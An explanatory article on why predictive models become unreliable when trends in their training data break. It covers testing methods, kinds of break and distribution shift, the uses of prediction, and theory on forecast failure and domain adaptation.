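# Reliability of predictive models when the trends in their training data break

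## What does a predictive model learn, and what is a break in a trend?

A predictive model is a rule that uses known information, the inputs, to guess something unknown, the outcome. The inputs might be a flight's departure time and the weather, and the outcome whether the flight arrives late. For a time series, a set of repeated measurements of one thing at regular intervals, the input can be as little as the date or the last few values. People use predictive models to estimate present facts that nobody has measured, to forecast, to choose actions and to search among untried possibilities. In every case the rule comes from past data. In *Forecasting*, a long review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) describe the premise for time series as a belief that one can find patterns in the historical values and use them to predict later ones. When the process behind the data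 changes, that premise fails, but a model fitted before the change keeps producing predictions that look no different from its earlier ones.

### Fitting a model and testing it

To fit a predictive model, a modeller starts with past cases whose inputs and outcomes are known. The modeller picks a family of possible rules, such as all straight lines, and a measure of error. A computer then searches the family for the rule with the smallest error on those cases.

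In a made-up example, a quantity follows 100 + 2t for 50 periods, where t is the number of the period, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of the readings lie within 5 of the line. The modeller has the 50 readings but not the formula. To fit a line a + bt, the computer chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of (reading − a − bt)² over all 50 periods. Squaring makes one large miss count more than several small ones. With this much data and noise, the fitted slope will nearly always be between 1.9 and 2.1, close to the true value of 2. A neural network may have millions of adjustable numbers where the line has two, and its training proceeds by many small corrections, but it too is fitted by reducing the error on past pairs of inputs and outcomes.

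This procedure does not separate causes from things that merely happened to go together in the training data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) repeats the well-known example of an image classifier for cows that relies on the green pasture behind them and may fail on a cow standing on a beach.

A small error on the training cases is weak evidence that a model predicts well, because a flexible enough model can reproduce those cases, including their noise. Modellers therefore set some cases aside, fit the model on the rest, and measure its error on the held-out cases. This shows whether the model has only memorised its training cases. It is a much weaker test of how the model will perform in the future, because held-out cases from the same years as the training cases share whatever was peculiar to those years. Suppose the modeller in the example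 holds out ten of the 50 readings at random. The line's typical error on them is about 5, which is the size of the noise, so no model could do better. Holding out the last ten readings is a stricter test, but it gives much the same answer because the slope was still 2 in period 50. No way of dividing those 50 periods can reveal a change of slope in period 51.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how large the gap can be. They trained networks to tell male from female sitters in 37,921 American high-school yearbook portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. Each network learned from portraits up to a cutoff year and was tested on held-out portraits from the same period and on later ones. The best convolutional networks, which recognize images by combining small local patterns, were right about 92.8% of the time on the held-out portraits and about 79% of the time on later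 ones. A much cruder network scored 69.3% on the held-out portraits and lost only 7.1 points on later ones. It was still less accurate on average across the later years, so the held-out results ranked the networks correctly but greatly overstated their later accuracy. In the most distant years, however, the models' accuracies converged and their ranking changed. The loss also depends on the task. When Holzinger and Colletti had models sort scientific papers by subject, most lost only about three points.

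Splitting the data by date, so that a model is tested on later data than it was trained on, gives a more realistic estimate of its performance than splitting at random. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Aeolus*, compared the two methods for seven models that predict late arrivals of US flights. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The average AUC was 0.639 when they split the flights at random and 0.582 when they split them by date. A split by date avoids this overestimate, but it still tests a model only against changes that have already happened.

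### Stable trends and stationarity

A trend is stable when its rule of change stays the same, even though the values it produces change. For example, the series 100 + 2t has a stable trend because it rises by 2 each period, even though it doubles from 100 to 200 in 50 periods. *What can be forecast?*, a section of an online forecasting textbook, describes the usual assumption that the environment will keep changing in the same way, so a volatile market will stay volatile and an economy with booms and busts will keep having them.

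Seasonal patterns are also part of the stable trend. If ice-cream sales double every July, a July without that jump would be surprising. The same textbook, in *Forecasting data and methods*, shows forecasts of Australian beer production that continue the quarterly ups and downs for two years. A model can do this only if its training data include the pattern, so for a model fitted only on summer sales, winter amounts to a break.

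Statisticians use a stricter notion, called stationarity. A series is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average and spread, do not depend on when one looks at it. A series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is not stationary, according to OTexts' textbook chapter *ARIMA models*, so the example series is not stationary. A series with irregular cycles can still be. The chapter counts the series of Canadian lynx numbers as stationary because they rise and fall on no fixed timetable, as the animals outgrow their food supply and the food recovers.

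Differencing, which means subtracting the previous reading from each reading, can often make a trending series stationary. In the example, it produces a series of changes that hovers around 2. According to Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing*, most statistical forecasting methods assume that some transformation will make a series roughly stationary. A rising series can therefore be stable in the sense that some property other than its level, such as its average change, stays roughly constant.

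The direction of a curve is therefore a poor guide to whether its trend has held. Hendry (2003), in *Forecasting Pitfalls*, notes that the UK price level rose a little over sevenfold from 1870 to 1970, an average of about 2% a year, and then sevenfold again in the next twenty years, an average of about 10% a year. Prices rose overall in both periods, but a forecaster who extended the earlier average rate past 1970 would have been badly wrong. A flat series can also break. A commute might take an hour every day for years, then an hour and a half every day after a bridge collapses.

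### Kinds of break

A break is a lasting change in the rule that generates the data. In a level shift, which Hendry and other economists call a location shift, the long-run average of a series moves to a new value and stays there. The commute is an example. In a break in slope, the series starts to change at a different pace or in a different direction. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry study one that occurred in the British demand for money after the Finance Act of 1984.

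A break in variance can leave the average unchanged. If a series averages 100 and its standard deviation rises from 5 to 15, 100 is still the best forecast, but the range from 90 to 110 now contains about half of the readings instead of about 95%. The relation between variables can also change, as when a rise in interest rates slows borrowing less than it used to. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) warn in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that past relationships can become a poor basis for prediction. These changes can occur together or separately, so the statistical framework in *Detection of Structural Distortions in Functional Time Series* (2026) uses separate break dates for the average, the noise and the dependence of each value on earlier ones.

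Breaks also differ in how they unfold. In a sudden break, one rule replaces another between one period and the next. Barboza and colleagues and *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) both distinguish two kinds of slower break. In the first, the rule changes a little at a time, as when a sensor slowly loses sensitivity. In the second, the old and new rules coexist for a while, each producing some of the data, as when a shop's customers switch one by one from cash to cards. Breaks can also recur, with an earlier rule coming back, as when an economy returns from recession to expansion. Recessions, unlike seasons, have no fixed dates, so a calendar doesn't help predict them.

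A method designed for frequent small changes will spread one large jump over many periods, and a method designed for rare jumps handles slow drift poorly. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) treats the choice between them as primarily an economic judgement and secondarily a statistical one. This seems right, because someone who knows that a tax changed in April has better evidence of a jump than the curve provides.

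An outlier is a single odd value, after which the old rule resumes. If a strike halves a shop's sales for one month, that month is an outlier, but if a competitor opens across the road and sales stay low, the trend has broken. The first low month looks the same in both cases, yet a forecaster should disregard an outlier and follow a break. The confusion is worst at the end of a series, where forecasts start. The review by Petropoulos and colleagues reports that outliers harm a forecast most when they fall among the latest observations, and that discovering level shifts promptly can improve accuracy when they occur near the end of a series.

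### Shifts between training and use

Much of machine learning deals with cases that have no natural order in time, such as photographs or patients. Researchers there use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The standard way to classify these shifts uses P(X), which is how often each kind of input turns up, and P(Y | X), which is the probability of each outcome given the input.

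In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector whose training pictures all come from sunny days. Snow changes the pictures but not what counts as a car. If the model fails, it is because its training data included no pictures like these.

Label shift is a change in P(Y), the mix of outcomes. Suppose that 80% of flu patients at a clinic have a fever with a cough, and 10% of the other patients do. In a quiet month, when 5% of all patients have flu, about 30% of those with the symptoms have it. In an epidemic, when 30% of all patients have flu, about 77% of those with the symptoms have it. The symptom rates in both groups are the same as before, but a model fitted in the quiet month will greatly underestimate the probability of flu during the epidemic.

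In concept shift the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that the same input calls for a different answer. A patient who develops resistance to a drug gets less effect from the same dose, and a model fitted on earlier patients will promise too much. (Many writers say "concept drift", and some, Barboza and colleagues among them, use that name for the whole family of shifts.)

The categories overlap more than the notation suggests. In the flu example, what a cough indicated also changed, only because the mix of patients did. Barboza and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which severely ill patients are both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change too, even though the treatment works as well as before for patients of the same severity. A model without data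 on severity cannot distinguish this from a real change in the treatment's effect. Holzinger and Colletti note that the different shifts rarely occur alone in practice.

### The example series after a break

The earlier series followed 100 + 2t for 50 periods, so its average had reached 200 by period 50. From period 51 the average falls by 1 each period, but the modeller doesn't know this and keeps using the old line. A forecast's horizon, h, is how far ahead it reaches, counted here in periods after period 50. At horizon h, the line gives 200 + 2h and the new average is 200 − h, so the forecast is 3h above the new average.

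Whether a miss matters depends on how much error was expected. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a given probability, often 95%. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus about 10, or nearly 11 after including the slight uncertainty about the fitted line. Real intervals can be uncomfortably wide. Hendry estimates that output per head in many developed countries has grown by about 2% a year over two centuries, with a standard deviation of about 3%, so without a model the range must run from −4% to 8% to cover almost every year.

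The other standard of comparison is a baseline, a very simple forecast that a model must beat to be worth using. *Simple forecasting techniques*, a set of teaching notes, recommends choosing one before trying anything complex. The usual baselines are the last value repeated (the naive forecast), the value from the same season a year earlier, and the last value plus the average past change. In the example, the baseline that adds the average past change would keep rising and fail along with the line, while the naive forecast would stay at about 200.

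| Periods after the break | Old line | New average | Line's miss | Naive forecast's miss | Chance of an outcome outside the line's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | 199 | 3 | 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 206 | 197 | 9 | 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 208 | 196 | 12 | 4 | 66% |
| 10 | 220 | 190 | 30 | 10 | over 99% |

At first the noise hides the break, because a miss of 3 is smaller than the ordinary scatter. By the fourth period the average miss is large enough to fall outside the interval, though noise will still bring about one reading in three back inside. The break is unmistakable by the tenth period.

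An interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. Coverage was about 95% under the old rule, but it averages less than 30% over the ten periods after the break. The modeller's formula for the interval doesn't reflect this drop because it uses the scatter of the first 50 readings. The break also makes the line less accurate than the baseline, the naive forecast. If the old rule had held, the naive forecast would have been 20 too low at the tenth period and the line almost exactly right. After the break, the naive forecast is 10 too high at that period and the line is 30 too high.

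## How do estimation, forecasting, prescription and prospecting differ?

The line in the example was a forecasting model, and each new reading showed how far off its forecast was. Many predictive models get no such check, or get one for only some of their predictions. A model's use determines how much feedback it gets and what must stay the same for its predictions to be right.

Estimation means using a model to infer something that is already true but hasn't been measured. Forecasting means using a model to predict what will happen by a stated future time. Prescription means using a model's predictions to choose or recommend an action. Prospecting means using a model to identify which untried or unobserved possibilities are worth pursuing or preparing for. A hospital in a city with a spreading respiratory infection could need all four. Prospecting has two rows in the table because it covers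 both searching among candidates and exploring possible futures.

| Use | The hospital's question | What is unknown | What must stay constant | When the truth becomes known | How a mistake shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | How many people have the infection today? | A present number | The link between recorded cases and all cases | When someone runs a survey, which may be never | A survey disagrees, or later events don't fit |
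| Forecasting | How many patients will need a bed in two weeks? | A future number | The share of infected people who need a bed, and the delay before they do | In two weeks | The count differs from the forecast |
| Prescription | Should the hospital open another ward? | What would happen with the ward and without it | The effect of opening a ward | Only for the option the hospital takes | Often unclearly, because nobody sees the other option's result |
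| Prospecting (search) | Which untested compounds should a laboratory try? | Which of them work | The link between a compound's structure and its effect, from tested to untested compounds | After a test, for the chosen compounds only | A chosen compound fails, but a good one left out does not show |
| Prospecting (possible futures) | Which possible epidemics should the hospital prepare for? | What could happen, and how bad it would be | The limits on what is possible, such as the ways a virus can spread | If an epidemic comes | An epidemic arrives that nobody prepared for |

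### Estimation and forecasting

Suppose the city has 200,000 inhabitants. This week 10,000 of them took a test at a clinic and 2,000 tested positive. The hospital wants to know how many people have the infection, tested or not. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, use a standard identity to explain why data with gaps cannot answer such a question alone. Applied to the city, it reads:

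P(infected) = P(infected | tested) × P(tested) + P(infected | untested) × P(untested)

If the tests are accurate, 20% of the tested 5% are infected, which is 1% of the city. The infected share of the untested 95% could be anything, so the total could be anywhere from 1% to 96% of the city. No computation on the same tests can narrow that range.

An estimation model infers the missing number from a relation learned elsewhere. If an earlier survey of randomly chosen residents found four unrecorded infections for every positive test, the model estimates 10,000 infections. Suppose shops have since begun to sell home tests, so fewer people go to the clinics and there are now nine unrecorded infections for every positive test. The true number is then 20,000, but the model still estimates 10,000 because its input is still 2,000 positive tests. The hospital would have to repeat the survey to discover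 the error.

Many estimation models have this form. *Predictive Modeling Motivation* describes "amplified asking", in which researchers train a model on a small survey and apply it to a larger data source to get estimates for places the survey was too small to cover. Google Flu Trends, which inferred current flu activity from web searches, was also an estimation model. Some estimates are much easier to check. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) mentions a Google algorithm that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from pictures of the retina. Its developers could compare the algorithm's answers with those of 54 ophthalmologists, who had classified more than 120,000 images.

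The hospital's forecast can start from its estimate. If one in a hundred of the people infected at a given time has usually needed a bed two weeks later, an estimate of 10,000 infections today gives a forecast of 100 admissions in two weeks. The hospital can check this by waiting and counting admissions, which makes forecasting the easiest of the four uses to score. If 200 patients arrive, however, the count alone can't show why. The estimate may have been too low, with 20,000 people infected rather than 10,000, or the infection may have become twice as likely to put people in hospital.

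### Why prescription needs the effect of an action

People who forecast an outbreak usually want to do something about it. According to *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (2020), a survey of methods, they then need to predict how new actions would influence what follows, as well as make a prediction from the current situation.

Suppose the hospital's model puts the chance of a bed shortage at 30%. Opening a ward costs $200,000 in wages and postponed operations, and a shortage costs $1 million, counting the harm to patients. Let p be the chance of a shortage, b the loss the ward would avert if one came, and c the cost of the ward. Opening the ward is worth it on average if p × b exceeds c. If the ward would avert the whole loss, p × b is $300,000 and the hospital should open it. If nurses are so scarce that the ward would avert only half the loss, p × b is $150,000 and the hospital should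 not. The forecast is 30% in both cases, so the decision also depends on b, the difference between the loss from a shortage without the ward and the loss with it, only one of which can happen.

Records of past shortages can mislead about b. If the hospital has opened extra wards only in its worst weeks, the records will show more deaths in weeks with an extra ward. A model can predict deaths more accurately by using the open ward as a warning sign, but a manager who took the same pattern as advice would close the ward. Hernán and colleagues give a real example from patients with heart failure, where an earlier hospital stay may help to predict death, yet nobody would try to reduce deaths by keeping such patients out of hospital.

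The same problem arises in deciding whom to treat. Sosa and Betancourt warn that an AI system asked who should receive a treatment may recommend the people with the highest predicted risk, who are not necessarily those who would benefit most. Suppose a drug would lower one patient's risk of death from 60% to 58% and another's from 20% to 10%. If there is only one dose, a doctor should give it to the second patient, whose risk would fall more. Statisticians write the average effect of a treatment as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, but any one patient's record contains only one of these outcomes.

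The best way to learn an action's effect is to assign the action at random, so that the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance. When researchers can't run such an experiment, they need to know what causes what. Hernán and colleagues show what goes wrong without this knowledge, using the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant deaths as an example. Birthweight is a good predictor of infant death, so an algorithm that follows associations may well adjust for it. But among babies of low birthweight, those whose mothers smoked die less often, which makes smoking appear protective. This happens because smoking causes low birthweight, and when a baby is light for some other reason, that reason is often more dangerous.

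Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal conclusion drawn from observational data, except in systems with known rules. A program that plays the board game Go can predict the position after any move, including moves nobody makes. Prediction and choosing an action are therefore nearly the same task for that program, but hospitals have no comparable set of known rules. Grote and Buchholz see the gap between predictions and interventions as a particular obstacle to using machine learning in public health.

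### Why prospecting lacks feedback on what it rejects

Suppose a laboratory has tested 500 compounds against the virus and has 10,000 untested ones. A model fitted to the 500 ranks the 10,000, the laboratory tests the top 100, and 20 of them work. This may be a success, but the laboratory's records don't show how many of the other 9,900 compounds also work. If 1% do, it has missed 99 working compounds, and if 0.1% do, it has missed about ten. It could estimate the rate by testing 500 of the rejected compounds at random, which would turn up about five that work if the rate is 1%, and probably none or one if it is 0.1%. Few laboratories will want to run 500 tests on compounds that their own model ranks low.

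Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, a label being the known outcome of a case. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) compares ways to screen job applicants using a firm's past records. The researchers had demographic data on every applicant but interview results only for those the firm had interviewed, so when an algorithm picked an applicant the firm hadn't interviewed, they had no result to score the choice against.

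Retraining on new results does not necessarily help, since the model's own selections determine which results are seen. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, described here in terms of loans. Every applicant would repay. One in ten has a feature with the value 1, and the rest have −1. The model multiplies this feature by a weight, which cannot be negative, and the lender accepts every applicant whose score is zero or higher. With any positive weight, the lender accepts only the applicants with the value 1, and all of them repay. Refitting the model on those loans pushes the weight to the highest value allowed. If the lender could see that the other applicants would also have repaid, the refitted weight would be zero, and the lender would accept everyone. The applicants never change, so selection can ruin a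 model without any break in the data, and here it does so while every loan is repaid.

The second sense of prospecting is close to what French writers call *la prospective*, usually translated as foresight. Futuribles' *Foresight requires an Exercise in Forecasting* describes it as exploring several possible futures, including breaks in present trends, and contrasts it with forecasting based on mathematical models. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) likewise stresses the full range of possible futures, not only the probable ones. Once someone has thought of a scenario, a predictive model can still help work out how it would unfold. A hospital might consider a new strain of influenza, a measles outbreak among unvaccinated children and a fungus resistant to every drug in its pharmacy, and ask what each would require of its staff.

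Feedback is scarce here too. An epidemic that the hospital dismissed can still occur, whereas a rejected compound stays untested, but unnecessary preparation is harder to detect. If an epidemic has a 5% chance of occurring each year, there is about a 60% chance that none will occur in ten years, so a decade without one is weak evidence that the hospital was wrong to prepare.

### Other ways to classify predictions

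None of these terms is standard, and even "forecasting" has several meanings. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), in *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, use the word only for statements about a variable's future values that are based on past observations of it, though the model may use other variables too. They add that people often use the same statistical methods to classify objects or to estimate past values. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses "forecasting" only for long-range predictions.

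Businesses commonly divide analytics into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive types. In IBM's version, set out in INFORMS's *The Analytics Journey* (2010), descriptive analytics summarises what has happened and is happening, predictive analytics extends past patterns to what could happen, and prescriptive analytics searches for the best action within given constraints. This scheme has no separate category for estimation. The article lists whether a transaction is fraudulent as a question for predictive analytics, although any fraud has already happened. It also lists which patients will respond to a treatment, which is a question about the effect of an action.

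The categories also differ between sources. The 2010 article put the search for root causes under predictive analytics, while Stryker's later IBM page, *What is prescriptive analytics?*, puts it in a fourth category, diagnostic analytics. The economist Jeff Prince instead uses "diagnostic" to mean estimation, that is, predictions about the unknown present, such as whether a patient has a disease.

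Prince's main complaint about the three-part scheme, in *A Paradigm for Assessing the Scope and Performance of Predictive Analytics*, is that it leaves unclear how to get from what will happen to what to do. Prince divides predictions into passive ones, which use data in which nobody has altered a variable from outside, and active ones, which use data in which someone or something has. Predicting which customers will leave a company is passive, and predicting how many fewer would leave under a new strategy is active. An investor deciding only whether to buy the company's shares needs passive predictions, while a manager considering a change to its prices needs active ones.

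Passive and active predictions also need different tests. Prince judges passive predictions by fit, meaning how close they come to outcomes in new data, and active ones by identification, meaning whether the effect can be determined from the data at all. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. In his terms, estimation is mostly passive, and prescription usually needs active predictions. Forecasting includes both, because he counts weather forecasts as passive and climate forecasts, which depend on what people emit, as active. The search for compounds is passive, since testing a compound does not change whether it works. But good fit on the tested compounds is not enough there, for the reason seen in the laboratory's records, and his two categories do not cover that problem.

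Some decisions need less causal knowledge than Prince's manager does. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person who wonders whether to take an umbrella with one who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is enough. The rain dance is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain. In their notation the payoff is π(x, y), where x is the action and y the outcome, and the gain from a little more of the action is

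∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂x)

The term ∂π/∂x depends on the outcome y, so evaluating it requires a prediction of y. The factor ∂y/∂x is the effect of the action on the outcome, which is zero for an umbrella. Opening a ward is mostly an umbrella problem, because it does not change how many people fall ill. A vaccination campaign is more like a rain dance, because it is meant to change the outcome, and it might succeed. Even when an action does not affect the predicted outcome, though, the decision-maker has to know how much the action would help. An umbrella's benefit is well known, but the hospital was unsure how much good its ward would do.

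Statisticians have an older contrast between explaining and predicting. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, by Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), combines that contrast with whether the work relies on observation or intervention, according to a summary by the Computational Social Science Lab at Penn, which Watts directs. The combination gives four kinds of modelling: describing a situation, estimating the effect of changing it, forecasting outcomes in similar situations, and "integrative modelling", which uses causal relationships to predict outcomes in situations not yet seen.

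This is the most useful of the classifications for studying breaks, because Hofman and colleagues treat an unintended change much like an intervention. Both take the model outside the conditions it was fitted in. An ordinary forecast belongs with "similar situations", but a break turns it into an integrative problem that the forecaster did not choose. Hofman and colleagues consider integrative work rare in their field.

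### How one model slides from one use to another

A model's formula does not show what people use it for. In *No AI Without PI!*, van der Aalst (2025) writes both predictive and prescriptive AI as a function from a set of features to a result. In his examples, one function takes a person's gender, age and education and returns a predicted income. Another takes those features and the income and returns "Credit" or "NoCredit". He says that the boundaries are not crisp.

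A model's use often shifts from forecasting to prescription in small steps. Suppose the hospital has a model that gives each arriving patient a risk score, the chance of needing intensive care within a week. Managers first add up the scores to forecast demand for beds, so 50 patients with scores of 10% mean about five beds. Doctors then begin to see patients with high scores first. A year later, the hospital adopts a rule to keep patients who score 20% or more and send the rest home. The hospital now uses the model to decide who gets care, but nobody has refitted it, and its accuracy figures date from when it only forecast demand for beds.

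Unlike the forecast, the rule assumes that admission helps, and helps most where the score is high. It also makes an assumption about costs. By the same reasoning as for the ward, a threshold of 20% makes sense if a needless admission costs one-fifth of what a needed one saves. If the managers chose 20% because it was a round number, they assumed this ratio without noticing. Sosa and Betancourt argue more generally that even well-calibrated probabilities, which match how often events occur, do not prescribe an action until someone specifies the costs, the constraints and the available interventions.

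The rule also changes the feedback. When the hospital used the score only to plan beds, it followed every patient and could compare scores with outcomes. Under the rule, it may never learn what happened to the people it sent home. Valdrighi and colleagues describe the same pattern in medical testing, where only patients whom doctors test get a final diagnosis. Among the patients who stay, early treatment may prevent the outcome that the score predicted, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm.

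A slide can also begin when someone replaces a hard question with one that is easier to compute, which Sosa and Betancourt call "target substitution". For example, an AI system asked whether a treatment reduces deaths might fit a predictive model and report the number attached to the treatment, which measures an association and not necessarily an effect. Newspapers do something similar when they present passive findings as if they were active. One of Prince's examples is the headline "A New Study Says Living Near a Pub Makes you Happier". An estate agent could reasonably use that pattern to guess which residents are happy, but it is poor evidence that an unhappy person should move.

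## Why does predictability depend on a stable trend?

Like every prediction from past data, the estate agent's guess about happy residents assumes that an old pattern still holds. When the pattern changes, the size of the error depends on what changed. Some very large changes leave forecasts right on average, while a modest change of another kind makes them consistently too high or consistently too low.

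### A series that returns to its average

Many series wander but tend to return to a usual level, as the number of patients in a ward may do. A simple model of such a series is

y(t) = m + r(y(t − 1) − m) + noise

where m is the long-run average, r is the share of any gap from the average that remains one period later, and the noise averages zero. With m = 2 and r = 0.8, a reading of 3 is 1 above the average, so the forecast for the next period is 2.8.

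Suppose m moves to a new value, m*, and the forecaster keeps the old model. After a reading of y(t − 1), the next outcome averages m* + r(y(t − 1) − m*), while the forecast is m + r(y(t − 1) − m). Subtracting the forecast from the outcome leaves an average error of

(1 − r)(m* − m)

The last reading cancels out, so the average error is the same every period, wherever the series is. If r is 0.8 and the long-run average m moves from 2 to 6, each forecast is too low by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average. The series climbs from about 2 to 2.8, then to 3.44, and eventually settles around 6. The old model still follows a reading of 6 with a forecast of 5.2, because it assumes the series will move back towards 2. New readings don't correct the error, since the model forecasts a return to the old average from each one.

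Forecasts further ahead have larger errors. The average error for a forecast h periods ahead is (1 − r^h)(m* − m), which is 1.44 for two periods, about 2.4 for four and about 3.6 for ten. As h grows, the error approaches the full shift of 4.

If m stays at 2 and only r changes, to r*, the average error after a given reading is (r* − r)(y(t − 1) − m). If r falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the forecast is 0.6 too high after a reading of 3 and 0.6 too low after a reading of 1. Readings fall above and below m equally, so these errors average about zero as long as the series is near its mean when r changes. The forecasts still become less precise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the one-step error rises from 1 to about 1.17.

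The way a modeller writes the formula can hide a level shift. The same series can be written as y(t) = c + r × y(t − 1) + noise, with c = (1 − r)m = 0.4. If r rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and c stays at 0.4, the long-run average doubles from 2 to 4. A forecaster should therefore check whether the average has changed, no matter which number in the formula did.

### Which mistakes make forecasts fail

In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) build a theory of forecasting around this difference. They define forecast failure as occurring when forecasts are significantly less accurate than expected from the model's past fit or earlier record. By this definition, forecasts of a volatile series can be poor without being failures.

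An economic model, in their account, has three components: fixed terms such as averages and trends, observed variables such as prices and incomes, and errors that nobody observes directly. A modeller can formulate any of the three wrongly or estimate it inaccurately, and any of them can change unexpectedly. This gives nine types of mistake, and their effects differ greatly.

| Component | Wrongly formulated | Inaccurately estimated | Changes unexpectedly |
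|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and trends | Can be serious, as when the model lacks a trend that the data have | Can be serious, as when the slope is wrong | The main cause of forecast failure |
| Observed variables | Less precise forecasts | Less precise forecasts | Little average error if the long-run averages stay put |
| Unobserved errors | Misleading prediction intervals | Misleading prediction intervals | More scatter, in both directions |

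A badly formulated model needn't fail. Suppose a model of ice-cream sales leaves out temperature. It will miss the peaks on hot days and the dips on cold ones, but it made the same errors in the training data, so its measured accuracy already reflects them. Its forecasts are right on average because fitting the model puts the effect of an average day's temperature into the constant. If summers become hotter, the model will repeatedly forecast too low. The omission causes this bias only because the average of the omitted variable has shifted.

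Clements and Hendry make a similar argument about overfitting, which they think forecasters have blamed too much. They assume that the number of observations is not very small relative to the number of variables, so their argument does not apply to a large neural network that has memorised its training cases.

A simulation of two variables, each of which depends on the previous values of both, illustrates the theory. In one run, every intercept and feedback parameter shifted by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the noise, but the long-run averages stayed the same. The graph looked almost identical to the one without a break. In another run, only the long-run averages moved, by three standard deviations, and the break was obvious. Hendry (2000) reached the same conclusion about the main cause of failure with a taxonomy that does not depend on a particular model.

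The British demand for money is a real example. M1 is the money people can spend at once, mainly cash and current accounts. Hendry's model of M1 used data from 1964 to mid-1985, and its equation for money had stayed constant for almost a decade. In 1984 banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and people came to hold much more money in them. The model's next-quarter forecasts nevertheless showed inflation-adjusted M1 falling while it was rising at its fastest rate on record. Almost all the outcomes lay outside the 95% intervals. This is the same error as forecasting 5.2 after a reading of 6. Unlike in the example series, the longer forecasts were mostly better than the next-quarter ones, because the model was forecasting growth and the long-run growth rate had not changed.

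Most standard economic forecasting models assume that variables will return to some average or long-run relation. Petropoulos and colleagues include vector autoregressions, general-equilibrium models and most volatility models in this class, and report that these models often make large, systematic errors. Forecasters can remove much of the error after a shift has happened, but this usually makes their forecasts less precise. Shifts can also affect estimates of an economy's current state, and *Explaining nowcast errors*, by Druba, Castle and Hendry, adapts a taxonomy of forecast errors to these estimates.

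The finding that level shifts are the main cause of forecast failure applies to forecasts of a level. A change in variance may matter more to an insurer that needs the range of possible losses. A finance ministry studying the effect of a tax needs the coefficient on that tax, and a change in the coefficient could make its advice wrong even if its forecasts remain right on average. Clements and Hendry note that a model can also forecast badly and still be right about policy.

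### A bound on the error in new conditions

No test on earlier data can reveal a later break, as the straight-line example showed. A theorem from machine learning shows which part of the danger those data leave out. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as spam and wanted mail. A modeller fits it in one domain, meaning one mix of inputs and one way of labelling them, and uses it in another. For every rule h in the modeller's family,

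error of h in use ≤ error of h in the training domain + ½ × distance between the domains + λ

The modeller can estimate the first term, the error in the training domain, with held-out cases.

The distance depends only on the inputs, so measuring it takes no labels. Any two rules in the family disagree on some share of the inputs in each domain. The distance is twice the largest gap between those two shares for any pair of rules. If one pair of spam filters disagrees on 2% of the old mail and 12% of the new, and no other pair has a larger gap, the distance is 0.2 and adds 10 percentage points to the bound. Those filters give nearly the same results on the old mail, so training could easily have picked the one that does badly on the new mail. In practice, modellers approximate the distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since the better the classifier does, the further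 apart the domains are.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training-domain error and new-domain error that any single rule in the family achieves. It is small if at least one rule works in both domains. When no rule does, λ is large, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that a modeller cannot hope to find a good rule for the new domain by training only on the old one.

Suppose a company's filter makes no mistakes on its current users' mail. Newsletters make up 20% of that mail, and these users all consider them spam. A new user receives the same mix of mail, so the distance is zero, but wants the newsletters. Any rule that treats all newsletters alike is wrong about them for either the old users or the new one, so λ is 20% if some rule gets everything else right. The bound is then 20%, which equals the filter's error rate on the new user's mail.

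Before the new user has marked any messages, the company has the same data it would have if this user hated newsletters, in which case λ would be zero. The company cannot tell the two cases apart by analyzing those data, because λ depends on labels from the new domain. The company can at least look at the new user's mail, but a forecaster in period 50 has neither the inputs nor the outcomes of period 60.

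The theorem assumes independent cases and yes-or-no labels, so it does not strictly cover the series that returns to its average, but the same division applies. When m moves from 2 to 6, the average reading that follows a 3 rises from 2.8 to 3.6, and no single line can predict both values. This change is a concept shift, and it cannot be predicted from past readings.

A model can do well even when the bound on its error is high, and if the distance between domains is large, the bound can exceed 100% and be uninformative. Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling to differ little between domains in practice. That is reasonable for the language tasks they had in mind, since a noun in a newspaper is usually a noun in an email, but it is a much riskier assumption about an economy after a change in the law.

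### What a stable trend does not guarantee

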